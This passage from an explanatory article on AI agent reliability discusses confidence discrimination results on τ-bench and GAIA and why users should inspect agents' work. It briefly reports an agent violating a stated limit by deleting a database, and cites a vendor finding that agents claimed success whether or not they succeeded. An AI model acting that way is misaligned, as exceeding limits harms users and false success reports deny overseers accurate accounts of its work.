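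An agent can violate a stated limit, as the deleted database shows. If a mistake would do serious damage, it is safer to make the forbidden action impossible. The shop owner can give the agent a copy of the spreadsheet, and an airline can require a person to approve refunds above a certain amount.

The user also has to inspect the result, and the agent's confidence is a poor guide to which results need checking. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and then calculated discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than a coin toss at distinguishing successes from failures.

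On τ-bench, discrimination was 0.72 for GPT-5.5 but only 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On GAIA, it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the newer model was far more accurate. One possible reason is that a better model no longer makes the mistakes that are easy to notice, so most of its remaining failures are hard for it to distinguish from successes.

Many agents became better calibrated, meaning their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. This helps less in deciding which tasks to inspect. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 30% that failed.

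As with single questions, agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that the result is right. Toloka, a data vendor, reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that on routine business tasks, retries often repeated the same wrong answer, models from rival companies made the same mistakes, and agents reported success whether or not they had succeeded. Toloka attributes this to agents misunderstanding company policies. The report is a vendor's blog post and weaker evidence than the Princeton study.

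For long jobs, it helps to inspect the work before the agent finishes. If an agent misunderstands the goal on the third of 20 steps, a user who sees only the final result can't correct it until 17 more steps have been wasted, and then has more to fix. Reviewing the plan and one early piece of work takes a few minutes. The user can also ask for evidence that is quick to check, such as a list of changed files, the test results or the passage supporting each important claim.

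The amount of inspection still needed depends on the kind of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study, so this isn't an independent assessment of it. But the gap fits the way agents work, since a loop of trying and checking needs something to check against. An agent can run tests on a program it has written, but no test can establish that a business strategy is wise.

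GAIA and τ-bench both test tasks whose results can be verified. An agent can search for a GAIA answer in many ways, but each question has one right answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how reliably agents handle work where people disagree about what a good result would be. Often only the user checks such work, and the effort this takes varies greatly. Anyone can judge a five-minute toast by reading it, but judging a long market analysis may mean repeating much of the research.
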